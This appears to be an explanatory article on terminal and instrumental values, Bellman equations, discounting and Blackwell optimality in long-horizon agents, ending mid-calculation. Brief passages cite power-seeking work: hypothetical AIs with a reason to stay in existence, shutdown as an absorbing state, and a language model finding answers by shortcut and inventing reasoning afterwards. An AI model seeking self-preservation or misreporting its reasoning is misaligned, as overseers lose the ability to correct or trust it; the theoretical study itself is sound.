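# Terminal and Instrumental Values in Agents That Optimise over Long Horizons

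## What are terminal values, instrumental values and long horizons?

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent values because of what that thing leads to. If someone who likes chocolate drives to the supermarket to buy some, they value eating the chocolate terminally and the drive instrumentally. The drive is worth nothing to them if the supermarket has run out. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions with some aim, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Philosophers also speak of ends and means, and AI researchers often say "goal" instead of "value".

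Agents differ in their terminal values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the examples of a hedonist, who may have happiness as a terminal goal, and a deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules and may value following the moral law above everything else.

An agent's terminal values are the things it values for themselves, and these can occur at any time. A common claim is that an agent that plans far ahead cares, in effect, only about terminal outcomes, and that everything earlier matters to it only as a means. If "terminal" means "valued for itself", this is close to a tautology, because whatever an agent doesn't value for itself matters to it, if at all, as a means. But "terminal" is easily misread as "final", which makes the claim much stronger by implying that a far-sighted agent is indifferent to everything that happens before the end. The distinction between means and ends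 doesn't support that stronger claim.

### Means and ends in a simple decision

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, makes the distinction precise with a model that has four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. Suppose your sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. Her probability of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of utility times probability, so giving penicillin scores 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and the agent gives it.

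Utility is assigned to outcomes, and expected utility to actions. Both are real numbers, but Yudkowsky treats them as separate types, in the programmer's sense, and calls it a "type error" to put one where the other belongs. In his example, a philosopher holds that a mother cares only about her own state of mind. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have valued that choice above the others. This answer confuses the utility of outcomes with the expected utility of actions. Every agent in the model picks the action it ranks highest, so we can't infer from that alone which outcomes it is trying to bring about.

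An "outcome" in this model is a whole course of events. Yudkowsky considers a case in which the sister's recovery leads to a black hole swallowing the Earth. Outcomes in the model do not lead to further outcomes, so "she recovers and then the Earth disappears" is a single outcome with a single utility. A utility function over outcomes can therefore give weight to events at any point, and does not inherently favour the last moment.

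The model has no instrumental values, however, because actions lead straight to outcomes with nothing in between. Instrumental values appear once the planner represents the chain of causes. If some state B regularly leads to C, then B has instrumental value to a planner that wants C, and the planner can look for ways to reach B. Planners usually calculate such values by backward induction, starting from the final outcome. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a computational shortcut, and a "leaky" one because it has exceptions. You need to get into your car to drive to the supermarket, but you would not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it. Instrumental values also change with beliefs. Someone who wants to give their sister penicillin to save her life would stop wanting to if they came to believe that it causes pneumonia, but they would want her to live just as much as before.

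Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, notes that terminal value can usually be assessed at a single event, or over the history up to some point, and that later events don't change it. Instrumental value depends on the future, and adding it up gives a meaningless total. Suppose the chocolate is worth 2, and finding the keys, starting the car and reaching the shop each lead reliably to it. Each of those steps is then worth 2 as well, and the four values sum to 8, even though the world contains only 2 units of terminal value.

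An observer who sees only a person's choices may be unable to tell whether they reflect terminal or instrumental values. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream. Yudkowsky concedes that it is also doubtful whether people themselves keep the two kinds of value apart.

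### Putting time into the model

The usual model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number) and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a *trajectory*. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

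R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In the chocolate example, the agent starts at home, where it can eat a stale bar from the cupboard, for a reward of 1, or drive to the shop, for a reward of 0. At the shop it can eat a fresh bar, for a reward of 2. After eating either bar, it enters a state called "done", in which nothing further happens and every reward is 0.

| Plan | Rewards in order | Total at γ = 0.4 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
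|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at home | 1, 0, 0, … | 1 | 1 |
| Drive, then eat | 0, 2, 0, … | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The *value function* V gives the best total the agent can expect from a state onward. Here V(done) = 0, V(shop) = 2, and V(home) is the larger of 1 and 0 + γ × 2. Driving to the shop gives no reward, but being there has a value of 2, and the difference is instrumental value. Marklund and colleagues translate the old distinction this way, with the reward function expressing terminal goals and the value function expressing instrumental ones. The translation is a little rough, because a state's value also includes any reward the agent collects there, and only the part that comes from later rewards is purely instrumental.

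The agent's choice flips at γ = 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a fork where the choice flips at the same value. It also has one where the best choice is left for very small γ, right for intermediate γ and left again for very large γ, so more patience does not always push a choice in one direction.

### What "terminal" can mean

The word "terminal" has three senses, and in the chocolate example what the agent values for its own sake is not what comes last.

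The agent values eating the chocolate for its own sake, so eating it is a terminal value. Here, "terminal" on its own always has this sense. The *end state* is the state of the world at the last moment of a planning problem. If the problem runs for ten steps, the end state is "done" at step ten, long after the chocolate has gone. "Done" is also an *absorbing state*, one that the agent cannot leave. Papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, call this a "terminal state". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as a state in which every available action leads straight back to the same state. An end state need not be absorbing. For example, a game with a fixed number of turns can stop in a position from which further moves would have been possible.

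The agent's one terminal value is a pleasure it enjoys near the start, and its final state is worth nothing to it. An absorbing state may even be one that most agents would want to avoid. Turner and colleagues use one to represent the agent being shut down.

### How far ahead is "far ahead"?

"Long horizon" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to how much an agent cares about later rewards, which γ measures. A reward 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.9, and about 60 per cent as much at γ = 0.99. A common rule of thumb converts γ to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. A *patient* or far-sighted agent is one whose γ is close to 1, or one that maximises its average reward over the long run.

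An agent can sometimes do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation horizon, over which plans are judged, from the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the planner looks. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each, and judged every plan at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The planner used a model of the world estimated from a limited number of short random trajectories. With little data, it could score better at γ = 0.99 by planning with a lower γ, and the best planning γ tended to rise as the data grew.

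The explanation is overfitting. At γ = 0, ignoring ties, the only rule of behaviour that can be optimal is to take the largest immediate reward. As γ rises, more rules could be optimal depending on how the world works, and a planner with a poor model is liable to choose one that fits the noise. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, also found that a shorter planning horizon can help, especially when the agent sees only part of the state. An agent that cares about the distant future may therefore plan only a short way ahead because doing so serves that future better, in which case its short-sighted behaviour would be weak evidence of short-sighted values.

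The phrase can also refer to the length of a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "50% time horizon" for each model. As Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this is the time a human needs for software tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. Fithian recomputed the figures for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that a model's climb from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than its climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The figure is a measure of capability in units of human working time. It carries no information about γ, and a model could finish a task that takes a person a week while caring about nothing beyond it. (METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities that matter for AI research are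 getting harder to measure.)

A training episode is the stretch of activity over which a training process adds up reward. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on why a trained model might come to look further ahead, calls a model myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current episode. Developers typically expect this sort of myopia, since training does not reward the model for anything outside the episode. But *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training is different from myopic cognition. Knowing the length of the episode is therefore not enough to know how far ahead the resulting model's concerns extend.

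### The claim in three versions

With these terms in hand, the claim that far-sighted agents care only about terminal outcomes splits into three:

- (a) The agent's utility is defined only on the end state.
- (b) A patient agent's choices depend only on where it settles, meaning the states it goes on visiting in the long run.
- (c) Patient agents with different terminal values act alike early on.

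Version (a) describes what the agent values. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, gives a clean case: a player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it by simple operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the final number scores. In a discussion under the essay, the general problem takes the form

u_L(x(T)) + Σ u_S(t, x(t), a(t)),

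where u_L is the utility of the end state x(T) and u_S is a short-term utility that the agent collects at each step t, from its state x(t) and action a(t). Version (a) is the special case in which u_S is zero throughout. Wentworth assumes this and does not derive it from the length of the game. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) he calls the assumption "load-bearing", because anyone free to choose the earlier rewards could make any behaviour whatever come out as optimal. One commenter on the first essay objects that, for humans at least, things can be pleasant or unpleasant right now.

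Version (a) is true of every agent if the description of the end state includes a complete record of how the world got there, because any preference over trajectories is then also a preference over end states. Version (a) therefore has content only if the description leaves out some of the history.

Version (b) allows for rewards along the way but holds that they stop affecting the choice if the agent is patient enough. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and then 0.1 at every step for ever. Version (b) predicts that a patient agent takes the 0.1. Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies at γ = 1 "ignore transient reward" because average reward dominates. The agent may have no end state, since it can go round a loop of rewarding states for ever. Average reward does not settle every choice, however. Both chocolate plans finish in "done"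 and have a long-run average of zero, yet any agent with γ above 0.5 will drive to the shop.

Version (c) compares different agents. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes three hypothetical AIs: one wants to calculate digits of pi, one wants to fill the universe with diamond, and one wants its reward button to stay pushed. All three have a use for factories and a reason to stay in existence. Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that agents with very different terminal values have reason to pursue the same means.

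None of the three versions guarantees the others. The three AIs could each collect rewards at every step, contrary to (a), and still all begin by building factories. Two agents that care only about the end state could choose different first moves if those moves are irreversible and the agents want different end states. A result about where patient agents settle may also not determine what they do early on. Turner and colleagues caution that their main theorem on average reward covers where such agents tend to end up, not which actions they tend to take on the way.

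## How does a planner derive instrumental values from the outcome it wants?

A planner that scores only the end state can use backward induction to derive the instrumental values it needs to choose its first move. The number game in Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* is an example small enough to work through by hand.

On each of the ten turns, the player applies one of four operations to the number held:

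- double the number if it is divisible by 5, otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1.

An operation that would take the number below 0 or above 99 has no effect. Suppose the score is the final number, so finishing on 60 earns 60 points.

### Working backwards

With no turns left, each number's value is the number itself. With one turn left, its value is the highest number the player can reach from it. So 97 is worth 99, because the player can add 2, while 98 is worth only 98, because adding 2 would overshoot and no other operation raises it.

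With two turns left, the player again looks at the numbers within reach, but now compares what each would be worth with one turn left.

| Number held | No turns left | One turn left | Two turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| 23 | 23 | 70 | 76 |
| 25 | 25 | 76 | 82 |

With two turns left, the best move from 98 is to subtract 1. Although 97 is a worse number to finish on than 98, it is a better one to hold with one turn to go. A player holding 23 with two turns left also does better by waiting to multiply. Multiplying by 3 and adding 1 immediately gives 70, from which the best finish is 72. Adding 2 first gives 25, and 3 × 25 + 1 is 76.

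Write V(n, t) for the value of holding the number n after t turns, and u(n) for the score of finishing on n. The whole calculation is then

V(n, 10) = u(n),
V(n, t) = the largest V(n′, t + 1) among the numbers n′ within reach of n.

The second line is a *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the method and called it dynamic programming. The planner works backwards instead of listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the results. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, objected that listing every sequence demands too much information. In the number game, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of moves from each starting number. Working backwards takes 4,000 look-ups (100 numbers, ten turns, four operations) and covers every starting number. This works because, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions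 must be the best ones for the state it led to. Bellman called this the principle of optimality.

If an action can lead to several different states, the planner averages their values, weighting each by its probability:

V(s, t) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t + 1).

Suppose adding 2 works only with probability p, and otherwise leaves the number unchanged. Then 97 with one turn left is worth 97 + 2p. From 98 with two turns left, stepping down to 97 is better than staying put only if p is above one half. The player's scoring hasn't changed, but the instrumental value of 97 now depends on how likely the addition is to work.

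Most treatments add a reward r(s, a) for each step, inside the maximum. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the value after the last step to zero, so all the value comes from rewards along the way. In Wentworth's game, all the value comes from the end state instead. The backward calculation is the same in both, so a planner that uses it need not care only about the end state.

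Bellman's work contains both kinds of problem. His general description has the planner maximising a function of the final state, but in one of his examples the planner collects gold as it goes, using one machine and two mines. Suppose a dig at the first mine yields 30 kg with probability 0.8, and a dig at the second yields 10 kg with probability 0.95. A failed dig yields nothing and destroys the machine. The first mine has the higher expected yield, 24 kg against 9.5 kg. The best policy, however, is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected yield to the probability of losing the machine. That ratio is 120 for the first mine and 190 for the second, so the planner should start in the second. This rule uses only the yield and risk of the next dig, but it maximises the expected gold over the machine's whole life. Bellman notes that such a simple rule fails in more complicated problems.

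### Where the agent's own values come in

The player's utility function u appears only in the condition for the last step. If 12 became the best number to finish on, this would change the earlier values but not the relations between them. From 23 the player can reach 23, 25, 22 or 70, so V(23, 5) must equal the largest of V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6) and V(70, 6), whatever the player wants. These relations come from the rules of the game, so in Wentworth's terms they are a property of the environment and not of the agent's goals.

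An observer can therefore check a few stored values without knowing what the agent is after. Wentworth compares this with a stored table of Fibonacci numbers, in which each entry is the sum of the two before it. Anyone who finds the neighbouring entries 3, 5 and 11 knows that something is wrong without looking at the rest of the table. Likewise, if an agent's table gives V(23, 5) as 60 and V(70, 6) as 80, the two entries can't both be right. (Errors of this kind are a live possibility when a system has learned its values instead of calculating them.)

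*Coherence of Caches and Agents* concludes that a system whose values break these conditions does not maximise any utility function over end states. This is correct about the stored values but slightly too strong about behaviour. Suppose someone doubles every stored value for turn 6 only. The Bellman equation then fails on both sides of turn 6, but the player makes the same moves and finishes on the same number, because it only compares values for the same turn. Inconsistent values cannot all be the best achievable scores for any u, but an observer has to look at the agent's choices to find out whether its behaviour serves some u.

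Because the conditions depend on the environment, competent long-range choices also carry information about the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can carry out sequences of up to n subgoals. An agent's failure rate δ is the largest proportional shortfall in its chance of success, compared with the best possible agent. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues, which indicates which goal is more likely to succeed. From enough such choices they can estimate the probability P of any transition between states, with an error of at most

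√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if a flawless agent can handle 51 subgoals. An agent with δ = 0.5 would need to handle 101 subgoals for the same guarantee. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its choices put no useful bound on these probabilities. The main result assumes the agent sees the full state of the world, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state.

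These results are about the agent's competence and do not show that it cares only about the end. The goals in the experiment are sequences of subgoals that the agent must complete in order, so success depends partly on how it reaches the end.

### Rewards along the way can justify any values

The conditions on earlier values are strict only because the game gives no points before the end. A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows what happens without that restriction. Take any value function V at all, however strange, and pay the agent this reward for moving from state x at time t to state x′:

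u_S = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1).

The reward plus the value of the next state is then V(x, t) for every action, so the Bellman equation holds.

Suppose someone declares that 23 with one turn left is worth 500 points. The possible final numbers are 23, 25, 22 and 70. If the moves to those numbers earn rewards of 477, 475, 478 and 430 respectively, every total is exactly 500, which makes the absurd figure correct.

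This construction makes all four moves equally good, so it reproduces the values but doesn't explain why a planner would choose one move over another. One can reproduce the choices as well by starting with a separate value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. *From r to Q* (2024), which applies these ideas to language models, recovers the reward as the value of the action minus the best value available in the next state. In the example, cutting three of the four rewards by 100 would make the remaining move better than the other three.

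The same rearrangement works with chance and an endless horizon. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, writes the optimal action values as the unique solution of

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Moving the last term to the other side gives a reward R for any Q. Since γ is below 1, only one Q solves the equation for that reward, so it must be the Q we started from.

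A theory that allows any rewards along the way rules out no behaviour, however long the horizon. The consistency conditions rule out behaviour only if utility is restricted to distant outcomes, and the Bellman equation does not imply that restriction. Anyone who applies the restriction to a person or a machine has to argue for it separately.

A few rewards along the way don't have to make the conditions trivial. In the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth accepts that the result extends to sparse rewards, as long as there is plenty of "empty space" between them. The essay itself compares this with electric fields. If we can place charges anywhere, we can produce any field, so we learn little from the field itself, but in a region without charges only certain fields are possible.

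### What an agent's choices can reveal

Many systems act without storing instrumental values. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training language models on problems with checkable answers. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (roughly, a word or part of one), and the only reward comes when a program checks the finished response. The value of a half-written response is then the average reward of its possible completions, but the training method never estimates this value. Instead, the method uses the fact that the changes in value from token to token add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model had a 60% chance of earning it at the start, the changes along a correct response add up to 0.4.

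An observer of a system like this may have only its *policy*, the rule that determines which action the system takes in each state. Wentworth asks whether any consistent set of values could produce a given policy, and tests this with a cycle of swaps. An agent that has a cookie at time 1 swaps it for a carrot instead of keeping it. If it starts with a carrot, it swaps that for a pizza, and if it starts with a pizza, it swaps that for a cookie.

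Whether a utility function over end states can explain the policy depends on how the agent handles ties. Suppose it picks at random between equally good options. If it always chooses one option over another, it must then strictly prefer that option, so at time 2 a carrot must be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza. No numbers satisfy all three conditions, so no utility function over end states explains the policy.

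Alternatively, suppose only that the agent never chooses a worse option over a better one, and can break ties however it likes. Each "more than" becomes "at least as much as", so all three foods must have the same value. The agent could still care about other things, but with enough cycles, the only utility function that fits is one that gives every outcome the same value. That function is compatible with any policy, so we learn nothing about the agent from the fact that it fits.

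*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* generalises this result, using the more lenient rule for ties. Suppose states A and B can both be reached from each of two starting points, and the policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. A and B must then have the same value, and so must the end states the policy reaches from them. Repeating the argument links end states into groups of equal value. If one group contains all the end states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which one it reaches. If there are several groups, Wentworth shows that some ranking of them makes the policy optimal.

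Suppose every state can be reached from every other, and the policy is always to stay put, as a rock does. Each state must then be at least as good as all the others, so all must be equally good. The proof doesn't require an adversary who offers the agent a series of losing trades, which is the usual way to argue that inconsistent preferences harm the agent.

An agent that values only the final outcome is often indifferent between routes to it. From 97 with two turns left, the player can add 2 now or on the last turn and finish on 99 either way. Xu shows that when several actions are equally good, a tiny change in the rewards can switch the agent from one to another while barely changing the optimal values. At γ = 0.99, changing the rewards by at most 0.001 shifts no optimal value by more than 0.1. A designer can therefore determine which route an agent takes by adding a reward for it that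 is very small compared with the value of the outcome. Without such a reward, Xu notes, a language model rewarded only for the right final answer may find it by a shortcut and invent the reasoning afterwards.

All these tests require different paths that lead to the same state. In an example from the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, someone chooses prize room A after entering by the front door and room B after entering by the side door. If only the room matters, these choices are consistent only if the two rooms are equally good. If the end state also includes the door used, there are four different end states and the choices are consistent.

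The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in the same discussion that the theorem is empty when the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet. The same is true of text generation as Song and colleagues describe it, because each state contains all the text before it. For any policy that picks a definite next token, we can score each finished text by minus the number of tokens that differ from the policy's choice, and following the policy then maximises a utility defined only on the end state.

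Byrnes thinks that different real-world paths can lead to the same state, as far as anyone can measure. Someone who cares only about the contents of a history ledger on 1 January 2050 could do as they please for 25 years and then hack into the ledger, but hacking the ledger would gain nothing for someone who cares about the history itself. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would count a preference about its contents as effectively a preference about trajectories.

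### Optimising at a distance

Wentworth describes the interesting cases as optimisation "at a distance", in which an agent acts now to influence something far off in time. It is always possible to redescribe such an agent as one that cares about its actions. If u(X) is the utility of the distant outcome X, give each action A the utility

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the action's expected utility, as in Yudkowsky's penicillin example. An agent that maximises u′ makes the same choices as one that maximises u.

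Being able to describe a system as maximising something is no evidence that it plans ahead. We can always describe a rock as "wanting" to do whatever it does, by giving that action a utility of 1 and every other action 0. But in a world where the rock could go anywhere, its policy of staying put maximises a utility over end states only if that utility values them all equally. The same is true of the agent with the cookie, the carrot and the pizza if those are the only end states.

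An agent that gives penicillin only to save its sister would stop if the drug no longer worked, while one that values giving it for its own sake would carry on. To tell the two agents apart, an observer needs to see what each does when the usual means no longer lead to the usual end.

### What the model leaves out

Wentworth acknowledges that the first essay covers neither chance nor approximation. Random transitions are easier to add, since the Bellman equation already has a version for them. An agent that can't see which state it is in is harder to handle. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concedes that this "completely destroys the proof", because the agent can't use a value for each state to guide its actions if it doesn't know its state. The agent may also want to store information for later, and an observer has to infer what it believes as well as what it wants.

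The second essay extends the argument to agents that are only approximately optimal. If such an agent sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, the values of A and B can differ by at most some small amount ε. The conclusion weakens as the chain of comparisons grows. Across ten links, the values of the outcomes at the two ends could differ by as much as 10ε, so the agent could have a real preference between them even if its choices are inconsistent at every link.

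Another commenter objects that the theorem assumes most of what such theorems are meant to prove. Traditional results start with preferences and derive a utility function from them, whereas Wentworth starts with utilities for outcomes and asks which policies fit. Wentworth replies that a system that makes and executes long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over distant things. The commenter still sees a large gap between having preferences about the future and relentlessly optimising it. The theorem doesn't close that gap, because it separates policies that some end-state utility could explain from those that none could, but gives no reason to expect that people will build systems of the first kind.

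Byrnes also objects that the first essay's wording suggests a "false dichotomy" between a system that coherently pursues a long-term goal and something as uninteresting as a rock. His counterexample is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants to act with honour and integrity all the time. Bob plans ahead, but how he behaves on the way matters to him for its own sake. The general formula can describe him, since it includes both a utility for the end state and utilities for each step. But the theorem relies on steps that have no value of their own, and Bob's concern for honour gives value to almost everything he does. Where all his options are equally honourable, now and later, his choices should still be consistent about money. Elsewhere, he may make a choice that makes no sense as a way of getting out of debt because he is keeping a promise.

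## When does a patient agent's choice depend only on where it ends up?

An agent can collect rewards at every step and still choose based only on where it ends up. Version (b) of the claim is true if the agent is patient enough, the rewards on the way to each destination stop after a while, and the agent's choice commits it to one destination.

### Letting patience grow

Suppose a path takes k steps to reach an absorbing state, which then pays s at every step for ever. If the early rewards are r₁ to r_k, the path is worth

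V = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏs/(1 − γ).

The last term comes from the fact that s + γs + γ²s + … adds up to s/(1 − γ), and the agent has to wait k steps for it. Multiplying by (1 − γ) turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards:

(1 − γ)V = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k) + γᵏs.

As γ approaches 1, the early part approaches 0 and γᵏ approaches 1, which leaves only s. Multiplying every path's value by the same positive number doesn't change how the paths rank, so an agent with γ close enough to 1 takes the path with the highest s.

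For example, path A gives a reward of 1 at each of the first ten steps and 0.5 at every later step. Path B gives no reward for the first ten steps and 0.6 at every later step.

| γ | A, first ten steps | A, afterwards | A, total | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.51 | 1.74 | 8.26 | 2.09 |
| 0.99 | 9.56 | 45.22 | 54.78 | 54.26 |
| 0.999 | 9.96 | 495.02 | 504.98 | 594.03 |

B is better when 0.6γ¹⁰ > (1 − γ¹⁰) + 0.5γ¹⁰, which requires γ¹⁰ > 1/1.1, or γ above about 0.9905. Choosing B gives up 10 units at the start and recovers them at 0.1 per step, so without discounting the agent would need 100 steps at its destination to catch up.

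The early rewards gain value as the agent becomes more patient. A's first ten steps are worth 6.51 at γ = 0.9 and 9.96 at γ = 0.999. These early rewards stop affecting the choice because B's lead in the later steps grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

How patient the agent has to be depends on the size of the rewards. If the reward at B's destination were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the agent would choose B only above γ = 0.9990. If A gave a reward of 1,000 at each early step instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.99999. Although a high enough γ exists in each case, no single value works for all possible rewards.

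The calculation also removes only rewards that stop. Bob, who wants to get out of debt and to act with honour, can act with honour for the rest of his life. His concern for honour therefore counts towards s and remains relevant however patient he is.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

There are two standard ways to define the best behaviour of a very patient agent. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set them side by side. A policy is *average-optimal* if it maximises the long-run average

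g = the limit, as T grows, of (expected total reward over T steps) / T.

Nothing the agent gathers in a finite time affects this average. Path A averages 0.5 and path B averages 0.6, and they would still do so if the early phase lasted ten million steps.

A policy is *Blackwell optimal*, after the statistician David Blackwell, if it maximises the discounted total for every γ above some threshold. Path B is Blackwell optimal in the example because it's the better path at every γ above 0.9905.

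Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's outline of the proof, the value of a fixed policy solves linear Bellman equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, there is a last value of γ at which any two of them change rank. Above that value the ranking is fixed, so the same policy remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

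In the 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues show that in worlds without chance, the ranking of any two paths can switch at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ rises from 0 to 1, where |S| is the number of states. They also show that if the agent can reach every available state in one step and stay there, the best policy at any γ is to go straight to the state with the highest reward. Patience affects the choice only if the agent has to give up reward now to get more later.

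Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, treat average-reward optimality as the same thing as maximising "terminal-state utility", where a terminal state is an absorbing state. In their simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player ends in one of three absorbing states: killed by a ghost, having eaten a cherry or having eaten an apple. The player then stays there for ever, so the long-run average is simply the reward of that state. (They use the example to count how many goals favour staying alive.)

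In this game, an agent that maximises average reward behaves exactly like one that cares only about the end state. This is because the agent spends almost all its time in that absorbing state, so the reward it receives there determines its average. A reward received only once, even at the very end, would not change the long-run average.

### How patient is patient enough?

The existence proof doesn't show how close to 1 the threshold is. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives limits that depend on the number of states, n, and the size of the largest reward, W, when all rewards are whole numbers. In a world without chance, an agent always chooses a policy with the best average reward once its horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds a figure proportional to Wn³.

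To apply the formula to paths A and B, we multiply all the rewards by ten, which makes them whole numbers with W = 10. The two paths need 21 states between them. The formula then guarantees the right choice at a horizon of about 61,600 steps, while the true threshold of 0.9905 corresponds to about 105 steps. The guaranteed horizon is so much longer because it has to cover the worst possible world of that size.

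Chance can make the requirement much stricter. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a world that works like a repeated lottery. In one version with seven states, the agent can stay at the start for ever and receive no reward, or it can give up 1 unit of reward to enter the lottery. It then needs six lucky draws in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, to reach an absorbing state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Any unlucky draw sends it back to the start, where it must give up another unit to try again.

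An agent that keeps playing eventually wins with probability 1, so its long-run average reward is 1, compared with 0 for staying put. But it needs a million tickets on average, and playing is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.999999. An agent with γ = 0.9999 should never buy a ticket, although it gives a reward 1,000 steps away about 90% of the weight of an immediate one. With n states and a probability of 1/M for each draw, the necessary horizon grows roughly in proportion to Mⁿ⁻¹.

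In version (b), therefore, how patient an agent must be depends on the world it is in. We can't tell just from a γ of 0.99, or even 0.9999, whether an agent is patient enough for its choice to depend only on where it ends up.

### What happens when destinations tie

Early rewards can decide even the most patient agent's choice if the destinations are equally good. Suppose path C pays 1 at each of the first ten steps and then, like B, pays 0.6 forever. B and C have the same long-run average, but C is better at every discount factor γ.

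We can see how the two comparisons fit together by writing a policy's value, for γ close to 1, as

V ≈ g/(1 − γ) + h.

Here g is the average reward, and h is the total by which the agent's rewards exceed or fall short of g on the way. For path B, g is 0.6 and h is −6, because the agent earns 0.6 less than g at each of ten steps. For path C, g is also 0.6 but h is +4. For path A, g is 0.5 and h is +5.

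The first term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while h stays fixed. A sufficiently patient agent therefore compares g first, and h only if g is tied. If h is also tied, the agent compares further terms, which depend on timing. For example, between two plans whose early rewards have the same total, it prefers the one whose rewards arrive sooner. As Allamigeon and colleagues explain, a policy is Blackwell optimal if no other policy beats it at any stage of this comparison. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore average-optimal, but an average-optimal policy may lose on a tie-break, as B does to C.

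An agent can need much more patience to resolve every tie than to find the best average. Allamigeon and colleagues show that, even in worlds without chance, the horizon needed for Blackwell optimality can grow faster than any fixed power of n. However, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that, with a computer's finite precision, a γ too close to 1 may recover only the comparison of g or h and lose the finer ones. It recommends a γ above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1.

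Ties between different destinations are rare if rewards can take any value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, for almost all reward functions, the same destinations are optimal under the average-reward and Blackwell criteria. But ties between routes to the same destination are common, and people often design rewards that make the destinations tie too.

When a language model gets a reward only for a correct final answer, every policy has a long-run average reward of zero, as with the two chocolate plans. Average reward therefore can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

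Discounting can, as Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues show in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If a correct answer earns 1 and has probability p, and a successful attempt takes L steps on average, the discounted value for γ close to 1 is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

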